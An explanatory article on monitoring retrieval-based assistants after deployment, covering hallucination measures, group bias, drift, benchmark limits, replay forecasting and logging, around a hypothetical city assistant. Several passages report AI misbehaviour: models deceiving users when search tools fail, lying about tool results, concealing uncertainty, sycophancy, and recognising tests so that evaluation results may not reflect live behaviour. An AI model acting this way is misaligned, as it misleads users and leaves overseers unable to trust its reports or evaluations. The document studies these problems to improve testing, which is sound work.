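# Testing retrieval-based assistants for hallucination, bias and drift after deployment

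## How a retrieval-based assistant works and how it fails

A retrieval-based assistant answers questions in ordinary language. It searches a collection of documents, or the web, and has a large language model (a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text piece by piece) write the answer from the results. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a model's knowledge stops where its training stopped, so on its own it cannot answer questions about a client's files or yesterday's news. RAG is useful because the document collection can change every day without retraining the model.

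The same flexibility makes these systems hard to test. Developers run most of their tests before release, on one version, under controlled conditions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a complement to these tests, post-deployment monitoring, which means any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation. For a retrieval-based assistant, this monitoring has to catch unsupported or false statements, worse service for some groups of people, and changes in behaviour over time.

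A hypothetical city runs an assistant of this kind on its website. The assistant answers 20,000 questions a week about benefits, permits and housing, drawing only on the city's own pages. The city's digital team built the software and rents the language model from an outside provider. At that volume, a 1% error rate means 200 wrong answers a week. The example closely resembles GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant. Its builders describe how it works in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

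### One question through the system

Before anyone asks a question, software converts the city's pages to plain text, cuts the text into passages, and stores them in an index that the assistant will search for each question. A separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Where the text is cut affects the answers. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, warn that very small passages leave some questions unanswerable, while very long ones bring noise into the answer. If a cut separates the city's table of permit fees from its heading, the index holds prices with no indication of what they are for. GOV.UK Chat's software keeps the page's headings attached to each passage.

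Suppose someone who has been asking about residents' parking permits then types "and how much for a second car?" Many assistants begin by sorting the message. In GOV.UK Chat, a language model separates questions that government guidance can answer from greetings and requests for advice, and an automatic check, or guardrail, blocks inappropriate questions.

The resident's message is useless as a search query because it mentions neither parking nor permits. A language model therefore uses the earlier conversation to rewrite it as "What does a second residents' parking permit cost?" *RAGSmith* (2025) gives "What about his patents?" as a typical message that needs rewriting. Some systems go further and have the model make up an answer to search with, because documents tend to resemble answers more than they resemble questions. Errors at this stage are hard to trace. If the rewrite drops the word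 "second", the search may find the right page, but the answer may still give the wrong fee.

The retriever, which selects passages, then computes an embedding for the rewritten question and scores each passage in the index by how closely its embedding matches the question's. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This search can match "second car" to "additional vehicle", but it is less reliable for form numbers and other rare strings. Keyword search is often safer for those, so many systems run both and merge the results.

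Retrieval returns a list of candidates, and some will be poor. An old press release about last year's fees may match the question as well as the current fee page does. A reranker, usually a slower and more precise model, then reorders the candidates. GOV.UK Chat's developers also weight results by document type to bring current material to the top.

Next, code assembles the prompt, which is the full text sent to the language model. The prompt contains standing instructions (answer only from these passages, cite them, and decline if they do not contain the answer), the best passages and the question. Because space is limited, the code leaves some passages out. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls it a "packing failure" when the passage with the answer never reaches the final prompt. A retrieval failure occurs when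 the search misses the right document. If the model had the evidence and still produced a wrong answer, the error is a generation failure.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and in most set-ups the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The instructions and the passages make the answer more likely to agree with the passages but don't guarantee it. If the passages lack some information, the model can still fill it in from patterns it learned in training.

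The last step is citation. The pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) ends with a citation for each claim, and GOV.UK Chat links to the pages behind an answer and encourages users to check them. A citation shows readers where to check a claim, but it does not establish that the page supports it. In many systems, the same model produces both the claim and the citation.

The developers of the city's assistant fixed the order of these steps. In an agentic design, the model's output determines whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Tang and colleagues stress that the stages stay the same and only what controls them changes. A tester may therefore see one search for one question and five for the next.

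### Unsupported answers and false answers

Suppose the assistant replies that a second permit costs $60 a year and that residents can renew it at any branch library. A claim is a single statement that can be checked, so this reply contains two claims.

The claim that the city's libraries renew permits is true, but the retrieved passages do not support it because none of them mentions libraries. The passages do support the claim that the fee is $60, since the page in the index gives that figure. However, the council raised the fee to $75 last month and nobody updated the page, so the claim is false.

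People use the word "hallucination" for both, and published definitions conflict. The official guidance for users, *About GOV.UK Chat*, explains it as confidently giving false information. *HalluLens* (2025) argues that the word should instead mean inconsistency with the model's input and training data, and that errors about the world should go under "factuality". Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, include both senses. They also separate text that contradicts its source from text that only adds to it, as the library claim does, and such additions can be true.

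Two measures distinguish these senses. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support, which is one half for the reply above. Factual correctness is whether the answer is true, regardless of what the passages contain.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction between faithfulness and factual accuracy precisely for whole answers. Under its faithfulness criterion, an answer counts as a hallucination if it contains even one claim that the reference text does not support. Under its factual criterion, an answer counts as a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific claim, such as a date, name or number, is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore a hallucination only under the faithfulness criterion.

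The city needs to make one adjustment to their definition before using it. Their reference is the answer key of a question-answering dataset, which a tester can more or less treat as correct, but a city web page deserves less trust. If the assistant had replied $75, it would have contradicted the page and been right, so contradicting the passages cannot by itself count as an error of fact in a live assistant. The Government Digital Service lists groundedness and factual accuracy as separate criteria for GOV.UK Chat, but it checks facts against GOV.UK's own pages, so an answer that repeats an outdated page could pass on both.

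The distinction also determines who has to fix the error. Whoever maintains the prompt and chooses the model should correct the library claim, and whoever edits the parking page should correct the fee. A reply can also be faithful and true but incomplete, such as one that omits that disabled residents pay nothing, and this is not a hallucination in either sense.

### Group gaps and stereotyped statements

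"Bias" covers several harms. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) sorts them into representational bias (how text portrays groups), allocational bias (who receives money, opportunities or services) and quality of service. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) defines a quality-of-service harm as one that arises when a system performs better for some groups than for others, such as when it works better for speakers of mainstream US English than for speakers of African American Language.

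That harm can be measured as a group gap, the difference in error rate or answer quality between two groups. For example, an assistant might give the right deadline for rent assistance in 95 out of 100 answers to residents who write in fluent English, but in 88 out of 100 answers to residents whose messages show that English is their second language. The gap is 7 percentage points. A reviewer who reads the answers one at a time may see only polite replies with some wrong dates, so finding the gap requires comparing the two groups.

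Reviewers can identify a stereotyped statement from a single answer. If the assistant answers a question about rent assistance and adds that immigrant families tend to fall behind on rent, the answer is faulty even if everyone who asks gets the correct deadline. Reviewers still have to agree on what counts as stereotyping. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) compares definitions of stereotyping and observes that different conceptions of the harm lead to different measuring instruments.

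An assistant can have either fault without the other, so a search for offensive wording cannot rule out a gap between groups. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that unfairness can enter during retrieval or generation. In the city's case, the retriever might rank the right page lower for unidiomatic questions, or the model might write a vaguer answer from the same page. Testers separate the effect of group from the effect of topic by using matched pairs, which are two inputs that are identical except for a sign of the demographic group of the user or the person discussed.

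### Drift and ordinary variation

The city's assistant will often give different answers to the same question asked twice in one minute. One cause is the random choice of tokens. Developers can switch this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models still give varying results at that setting. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes with the load. This causes small numerical differences, which can change the choice between two nearly equally probable tokens.

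In a system with several stages, repeated runs can diverge before the system writes its final text. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), a study of a deployed company assistant, sorts the points of divergence into five categories: the choice of tool or document collection, the searches, the reasoning, the number of steps, and the final text.

Drift is a change over time in the assistant's behaviour beyond this ordinary variation. Suppose that at launch the answer to the permit question mentions proof of address with probability 0.9. Two runs on the same day will then disagree on that point 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), although nothing has changed. If the probability falls to 0.6 by the spring, the assistant has drifted. Detecting this takes repeated runs on both dates, because a single answer from each cannot distinguish drift from ordinary variation.

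*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) includes this precaution in an experiment on the effect of the document collection. For each question and collection size, the experimenters sent the same prompt and passages twice to measure ordinary variation, which they could then compare with any change that came from the documents.

Drift in this sense is sometimes desirable. When the city corrects the parking page, the assistant's answer should change from $60 to $75.

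### What can change after launch

The city controls only part of its own assistant.

| What changes | Example in the city's assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version replaces the one the city tested | The model provider; the city chooses among the versions on offer |
| Serving set-up | New hardware or software on the servers, or a different temperature | The provider or cloud host; the city for the settings it can reach |
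| Prompt | A developer shortens the instructions | The city's digital team |
| Retriever | A new embedding model, or five passages per question instead of ten | The digital team, and the supplier of the embedding model |
| Index | An update fails overnight and new pages are missing | The digital team |
| Source documents | The housing department rewrites its eligibility page | Editors in each department |
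| Users | A new benefit brings thousands of questions of a kind nobody asked before | Nobody |

The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, the official record of GOV.UK Chat published in October 2025, illustrates this division. It lists exact version numbers for the language model, from Anthropic, and the embedding model, from Amazon, both of which run on Amazon's cloud. The searchable store held about 100,000 pages in roughly 700,000 passages, and its contents changed daily because the publishing system automatically sends each new or revised page to the index. The answers of an assistant like this can therefore change from one day to the next without any action by its developers.

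The parts also depend on each other. GOV.UK Chat uses language models to sort questions, write answers and check the answers before release, so a new model version can change all three steps. Barnett and colleagues note that changing the embedding model means re-indexing every passage. The provider may also change the model or the product around it without involving the city. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information needed for monitoring.

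### Graders, benchmarks, probe sets and live samples

A grader, often called an "LLM judge" in the literature, is a language model that marks another model's answers. The city could give a grader the passages and the reply about permits and ask whether the passages support each claim in the reply. Graders can mark thousands of answers a week, but they make mistakes, and a grader's model version can change.

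An offline benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, used to test an assistant outside live use. Before launch, city staff might write 500 questions with ideal answers and score each candidate version of the assistant against them. The Government Digital Service keeps such test sets for GOV.UK Chat, some with ideal answers and others with the correct category for each question.

A probe set is a fixed list of questions that testers put to the live assistant repeatedly, for instance the same 200 every night. Since the questions stay the same, a lasting change in the answers must come from the assistant or its documents, not from a change in what residents ask. A benchmark can use the same list, but the probe set tests the live assistant. It could therefore catch last night's failed update, which a benchmark run on a test copy with last month's index would miss. Neither can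 reveal problems with questions that nobody thought to include.

For those, the city needs a live sample, a set of real questions and answers drawn from its traffic, such as 400 of the week's 20,000. But real questions have no answer key, and their mix shifts, so a worse score in May than in April may mean only that May's questions were harder. Barnett and colleagues concluded that validating these systems is feasible only during operation. The Government Digital Service uses both test sets, to compare versions during development, and automated monitoring of live use, to flag possible problems for human review.

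## What benchmark scores predict about live use

The city's staff have 500 test questions with ideal answers, which they can easily run against a new version of the assistant. The result is easiest to interpret when they compare two versions. Suppose the digital team shortens the prompt. Both versions fail on 8 questions, only the old one fails on another 22, and only the new one on another 10. Both versions had the same questions and documents, so these cannot explain the difference. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur about one time in twenty, so the result is fair evidence for the shorter prompt.

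Benchmark comparisons between models sometimes carry over well to live use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its GPT-5 models, gives offline and live results for sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the older GPT-4o to 0.052 for the new model, a drop of 64%. In early live trials, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

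The live error rate is harder to estimate from a benchmark. The old version of the city's assistant failed on 6% of the test questions and the new one on 3.6%, but residents ask different questions, and the documents keep changing. Staff therefore cannot predict next week's number of wrong answers by multiplying either percentage by the week's 20,000 questions.

### One model, error rates from 0.7% to 40%

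The GPT-5 card dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced the models in it. The card is still useful because OpenAI ran several factual tests on the same models. The table compares gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before answering, with its predecessor, o3.

| Test | Web search | What the percentage counts | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production-like prompts | On | Claims with an error | 4.5% | 12.7% |
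| Production-like prompts | On | Answers with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% |
| LongFact, concepts | On | Claims with an error | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | On | Claims with an error | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| FActScore | On | Claims with an error | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| LongFact, concepts | Off | Claims with an error | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| LongFact, objects | Off | Claims with an error | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| FActScore | Off | Claims with an error | 3.7% | 24.2% |
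| SimpleQA | Off | Questions answered wrongly | 40% | 46% |

The production-like prompts resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A grader with web access picked out the factual claims in each answer and checked them, and human checkers agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. LongFact has machine-written questions that require long answers about particular things or broad concepts. FActScore tests biographies of notable people, and SimpleQA tests short factual answers. All of these tests measure factual correctness, not faithfulness.

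Every test favoured gpt-5-thinking over o3, so any of them would have been enough to choose between the two models, but the size of the improvement varied. On LongFact and FActScore, o3's error rate was between 5.4 and 6.5 times as high as gpt-5-thinking's. On the production-like prompts, OpenAI found it was only 2.8 times as high. The public tests with search on would have led a reader to expect at most 1% of gpt-5-thinking's claims to be wrong, but the rate on ordinary ChatGPT questions was more than four times that.

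The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. On the production-like prompts, gpt-5-thinking's answers contained about 7.5 claims each, so an error rate of 4.5% per claim means roughly one wrong claim for every three answers. Only 4.8% of answers had a major error, so most of the wrong claims were probably minor.

Search reduced o3's errors far more on biographies than on broad concepts. OpenAI measured an error rate on biographies of 24.2% without search and 5.7% with it. On LongFact's concept questions, the rate was 5.9% without search and 4.5% with it. A model can discuss a broad concept from memory, but it often gets the dates and places in one person's life wrong. Permit fees and deadlines are similar details, so a failed search would probably increase the city assistant's errors more than a test on general topics suggests.

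Figures for the same model can also differ between publications. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%*, a news site's summary of a later OpenAI card, reports that GPT-5 Thinking made errors in 1.1% of claims and major errors in 7.3% of answers. The first figure is a quarter of its August 2025 level, and the second is 1.5 times its earlier level. New prompts, a new grader or new definitions would explain that pattern better than a change in the model.

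### Guessing without search

Readers can also mistake the "hallucination rate" published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, for a live error rate. In its closed-book test, AA-Omniscience, models answer factual questions without searching. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, which means the model guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly instead of declining.

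That calculation excludes questions answered correctly. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest is wrong on about 6% of all questions. If it answers 40% correctly, the same 59% rate makes it wrong on about 35% of all questions.

The SimpleQA results in the GPT-5 card show how misleading Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate can be. The rate divides wrong answers by all questions the model didn't answer correctly. The larger model, gpt-5-thinking, was right on 55% of questions and wrong on 40%. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% and wrong on 26%, and apparently declined the rest. The larger model's rate would therefore be 89% (40 out of 45) and the smaller one's 33% (26 out of 78). The smaller model's rate is lower because it declined more often, even though it answered far fewer questions correctly.

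How well a retrieval-based assistant answers depends on whether its search finds the right page and whether the model keeps to that page, and a closed-book test tests neither. It is informative mainly about cases where the search finds nothing useful, which can be tested more directly. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI disabled browsing tools or made them return errors, and classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, against 11% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which the model gets a task that needs search while the search tool is unavailable, and fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed ten times as often as Astra. The city could send 100 of its own questions with an empty list of passages and count the answers that state a fee or a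 deadline anyway.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Test writers often collect difficult questions because easy ones rarely distinguish two good versions. OpenAI did this for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), using conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It had the newer models answer, then counted how many answers contained any error and how many repeated the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. In the September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports substantially fewer errors than Sol made, especially at settings that allow little reasoning. It also warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use.

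Flagged conversations are good for checking whether known errors return. They are less reliable for comparing models, because the selection can favour the newer one. If two models each get 5% of questions wrong, but mostly different questions, a test built only from the older model's errors will show the older model failing nearly all of them and the newer one perhaps 5%, even though the two are equally accurate. OpenAI drew its flags from users of "prior models" in general, so it is hard to tell how much this affected its comparison. Users also flag only the errors they notice, and a resident who believes the outdated $60 permit fee has no reason to report it.

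The city's own benchmark may be too easy. The people who wrote its questions knew which page held each answer and probably used complete sentences that share words with that page. A benchmark without follow-ups such as "and how much for a second car?" does not test the rewriting step.

### Frozen documents and wrong answer keys

To make a test repeatable, its designers have to keep its environment fixed. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on one computer-use benchmark for an "offline set", the part that works without the internet. These results are easier to reproduce, but they can't measure how a system handles live pages.

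The city tests its assistant on a frozen copy of its document collection. If staff copied the index in March and wrote the ideal answers from the same pages, both will still list the permit fee as $60 after the council raises it to $75. The assistant will pass that test question while giving the wrong fee to every resident who asks. Staff would need to update the index and the ideal answer together. If they updated only the ideal answer, the assistant would fail for faithfully reporting the $60 on the copied page, and if they updated only the index, it would fail for correctly answering $75. Each ideal answer needs a date and a link to its source page so that staff know which answers to recheck when a page changes.

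Some answer keys contain mistakes from the start. If 15 of the 500 ideal answers are wrong, an assistant that is always right scores 97%, and one that repeats the key's mistakes scores higher. A difference of two or three points between good versions may therefore come entirely from mistakes in the key.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecasts of how often OpenAI's models would misbehave with the rates seen after release. They found that they had mistakenly recorded one reference rate as 74 per 100,000 answers instead of 267.7, which had made their own method look better.

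### Saturated tests and leaked answers

A benchmark is saturated when good systems all score near its ceiling, so it no longer separates them. The GPT-5.6 card shows this with HealthBench, a family of tests of answers about health. On HealthBench Consensus, GPT-5 scored 95.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.5, and the models between them stayed within two points of those scores. That test therefore showed no progress over almost a year of releases, although the same two models scored 46.2 and 60.5 on HealthBench Professional.

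An assistant with a perfect benchmark score can still make many errors in live use. If the city's assistant answers all 500 test questions correctly, its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as 0.6% (the usual 95% upper limit, three divided by the number of questions). At 20,000 questions a week, that is up to 120 wrong answers, even if the test questions perfectly represent what residents ask.

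Leakage occurs when a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data and the model can recall them. The GPT-6 card describes a possible case. The smaller GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On a version that OpenAI built from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, the same model succeeded at most 5.5% of the time. OpenAI believes exposure to the older flaws may have inflated the first score. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, so leakage may not account for the whole gap.

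The city's pages have been on the public web for years, so the language model may have learned the permit fee in training. It could answer the benchmark question correctly even if the retriever returned nothing, and the score would not reveal the broken search. Staff can check for this by running all 500 questions without any passages. Questions the model still answers correctly are poor tests of retrieval and can be replaced with questions about newly published pages.

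### What a score counts

A benchmark's name can also be misleading. The launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives results on an "internal hallucination benchmark", 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reported these as the models' hallucination rates. But the launch page lists the benchmark under alignment, alongside tests of whether the model keeps within its limits. It also reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which is close to the ratio between the two benchmark scores. The benchmark may therefore count only false statements about what the model can do, such as an offer to telephone the housing office when it can't make calls, and leave out errors about the world.

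Outsiders have little information for judging the score. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the launch page to trace the figure from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had corrected figures to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. With 500 items, a score of 4.2% is compatible with true rates from roughly 2.5% to 6%, and with 5,000 items the range narrows to between 3.6% and 4.8%.

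### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave better in tests than in live use. To find out how easily models can tell the difference, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and judge whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of records in each of six groups of conventional tests, which covered mathematics, coding, question answering and deception. Most of the tests were recognisable from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

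A model may recognise a test when asked without acting on that recognition. Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might be overseeing or grading it. Such thoughts appeared in 62% of the runs that tested for scheming and 76% of those that tested for cheating, but in under 1% of runs on a set of difficult questions from OpenAI's own research. Test recognition is therefore a serious problem for tests of honesty, but the evidence that it distorts ordinary factual benchmarks is much weaker. Williams and colleagues didn't measure whether models check facts more carefully when tested.

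The problem may be growing. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose findings appear in the GPT-6 Astra card, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

### Forecasting from past conversations

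One way to get realistic questions is to reuse real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a five-step method called deployment simulation. It is a form of replay, which means running past real conversations through a different version of the system.

1. Evaluators draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
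2. The new model writes the next answer, in conditions as close to live use as they can make them.
3. An automated audit looks through the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, a grader with fixed instructions marks the answers. The share it marks as faulty is the forecast.
5. After release, the evaluators apply the same graders to live conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

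OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It measured accuracy by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller, and the median ratio was 1.5. If the observed rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were around tenfold, though one for GPT-5.4 reached 21-fold.

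The simulation's forecasts were better at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", an older test made from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the live rate of disallowed content, such as harassment, changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

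It takes much less work to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, but an evaluator learns which kinds those are only after release.

Four of the categories concern factual answers or tool use. "Fabricated facts" covers only cases where the model's reasoning identifies the information as untrue, so repeating the outdated permit fee in error would not count. "Lying about tools" includes misstating what a tool returned, which is similar to misreporting a retrieved passage. "Calculator hacking" means using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

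| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |

The simulation accurately forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools. Its other three forecasts were less accurate than reusing the old rates, and it predicted that fabricated facts and calculator hacking would become less common when both became more common. A developer could reasonably use such forecasts to decide what to investigate before release, but not to promise users a particular error rate.

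To find out why forecasts missed, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the live rates. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system. Without those differences, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They also found that misbehaviour rates often changed more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of that.

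A forecast can be checked only if the method of measurement stays the same. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card that it could not fairly validate its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation software in the meantime.

Replayed conversations look much less like tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, close to the 5.4% for real ones. But when OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the newer model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The two rates are not strictly comparable because a mixture of models produced the original traffic.

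Because outsiders have no access to private conversations, OpenAI repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that WildChat was a far worse guide for six categories related to tools and longer tasks, including all four in the table. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the study contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A public collection like this has limited use for forecasting how an assistant handles search results.

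### Replaying an assistant that searches

The published accuracy figures come mostly from general chat. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attached files, in which a model works from supplied documents much as the city's assistant does. OpenAI also says that web search makes replay difficult because the results keep changing.

Suppose the city wants to replay March's conversations through a new model in June. It could save the passages the retriever returned in March and give them to the new model. This tests how the new model writes from fixed evidence, but not how it searches. The new model might have rewritten the resident's question differently or searched a second time, and so received different passages.

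The new model can instead run a real search of June's index, but the conversation is still from March. An earlier answer may give the permit fee as $60 while the newly retrieved page gives $75, a contradiction that few live conversations would contain. A resident's question about "this month's deadline" retrieves the deadline for the wrong month. If the error rate rises, staff can't tell whether the model or the documents caused it.

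OpenAI faced a similar choice with coding tasks, where a model reads and changes files. It used a second model to simulate the tools' responses and gave that model the original record, a copy of the code from the time of the conversation, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model worked without these aids and 49.5% when it had them, where 50% is chance.

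Because the city owns its index, it can take the simpler approach of saving a dated copy every night. The new model can then run its own searches on the documents as they stood on the day of each conversation. Someone testing an assistant that searches the open web usually has no such copy. The saved copies also help staff separate the effects of a new model from those of new documents.

The city does not need 1.3 million conversations, because factual errors are far more common than the misbehaviour OpenAI was tracking. If 5% of answers contain a major error, replaying 2,000 conversations will estimate that rate to within about one percentage point, not counting the grader's own mistakes. The estimate describes only March's questions and pages. If a new housing benefit started in July, people would ask questions that do not appear in the spring's conversations.

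## Logging answers and choosing a sample to test

The city can replay March's conversations in June, or check any past answer, only if it logged the conversations in enough detail at the time. For example, if a resident complains that the assistant gave the wrong permit fee and the log holds only the question and the answer, staff can confirm the mistake but can't tell whether the search, the model or the page itself caused it.

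### What to record with each answer

| Field | What staff cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Question and earlier messages | Judge whether the answer fits what the resident asked, or replay the conversation |
| Rewritten query, or every query if there were several | Tell a bad rewrite from a bad search |
| Passages found and passages sent to the model, with page versions | Measure faithfulness, or trace a false answer to an outdated page |
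| Prompt version | Separate the effect of new instructions from that of a new model |
| Exact identifier of each model | Compare answers before and after a model change |
| Settings, such as temperature and number of passages | Repeat the question under the same conditions to measure ordinary variation |
| Answer as the resident saw it | Run any test of the answer |
| Citations | Check whether the cited page supports the claim |
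| Time | Establish which fee applied that day, or compare one week with another |
| Conversation code | Calculate a correct margin of error when several answers come from one conversation |

Nightly copies of the index cannot replace saved page versions because they can miss text the assistant used. If the city's index takes in each revised page automatically, as GOV.UK Chat's does, the assistant may answer at noon from text that an editor replaces before the next copy. Staff can save space by storing each version of a page once and logging, with each answer, a short code calculated from the page's text.

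The model identifier should be exact, because a label such as "latest" could cover several models in a year. The Government Digital Service lists an identifier for GOV.UK Chat's language model that includes a date, 14 May 2025. In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) recommend version control for prompts too, using software that keeps every earlier wording.

These records are often scattered, because the website, the search store and the model's host may each keep a separate log. Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. If all three systems record the same request number, staff can reassemble one answer's history.

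The log should also include the questions that the city's assistant declines. If it starts declining the hardest ones, the share of false answers will fall, but some residents will get no answer. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

### Consent, personal data and retention

Residents may mention debts, illnesses or their immigration status, so these logs can be very sensitive. The privacy notice in the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* gives users' consent as the legal basis for processing their data. If the city logs questions only from residents who consent, its error rate covers only those questions.

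GOV.UK Chat's software checks each question for patterns typical of phone numbers, email addresses and payment cards. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. Only accepted questions enter the database, so no later sample can include the rejected ones. The city should at least count them. Pattern matching will also miss personal details in a sentence such as "my son has epilepsy". Replacing personal details with labels keeps more questions in the sample, but it can remove something the answer depended on, such as the street that determines a resident's parking zone.

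Removing names from the log may not be enough to keep users anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and activity details can help outsiders identify a user. The Government Digital Service uses a code to group each person's conversations, which helps with the statistics but means the log reveals more about each person.

The Government Digital Service keeps GOV.UK Chat conversations on its servers for 12 months, even if the user clears the history on their phone. Buckinghamshire Council's *Privacy for our AI Virtual Assistant and live chat* sets a two-year retention limit for live chats. Croydon Council keeps transcripts from its AI assistant partly to review accuracy.

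Early deletion can leave researchers with worse data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so they tracked the trend over a year using more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Such conversations became more common in that data, but they could not rule out a change in who was giving ratings. The city could avoid relying on rated conversations by marking a random sample every week and keeping the counts after it deletes the conversations, but staff could not re-mark those answers if they later changed their definition of an error.

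### Four sources of test cases

| Source | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of traffic | The share of all answers that are false in that period | A precise rate for a rare topic |
| Stratified sample, with a set number from each topic | A rate for each topic, and an overall rate after weighting | The overall rate from the raw total |
| User complaints | How many complaints arrive, and about what | The error rate, overall or by topic |
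| Probe set | Change over time on the same questions | The error rate on residents' questions |

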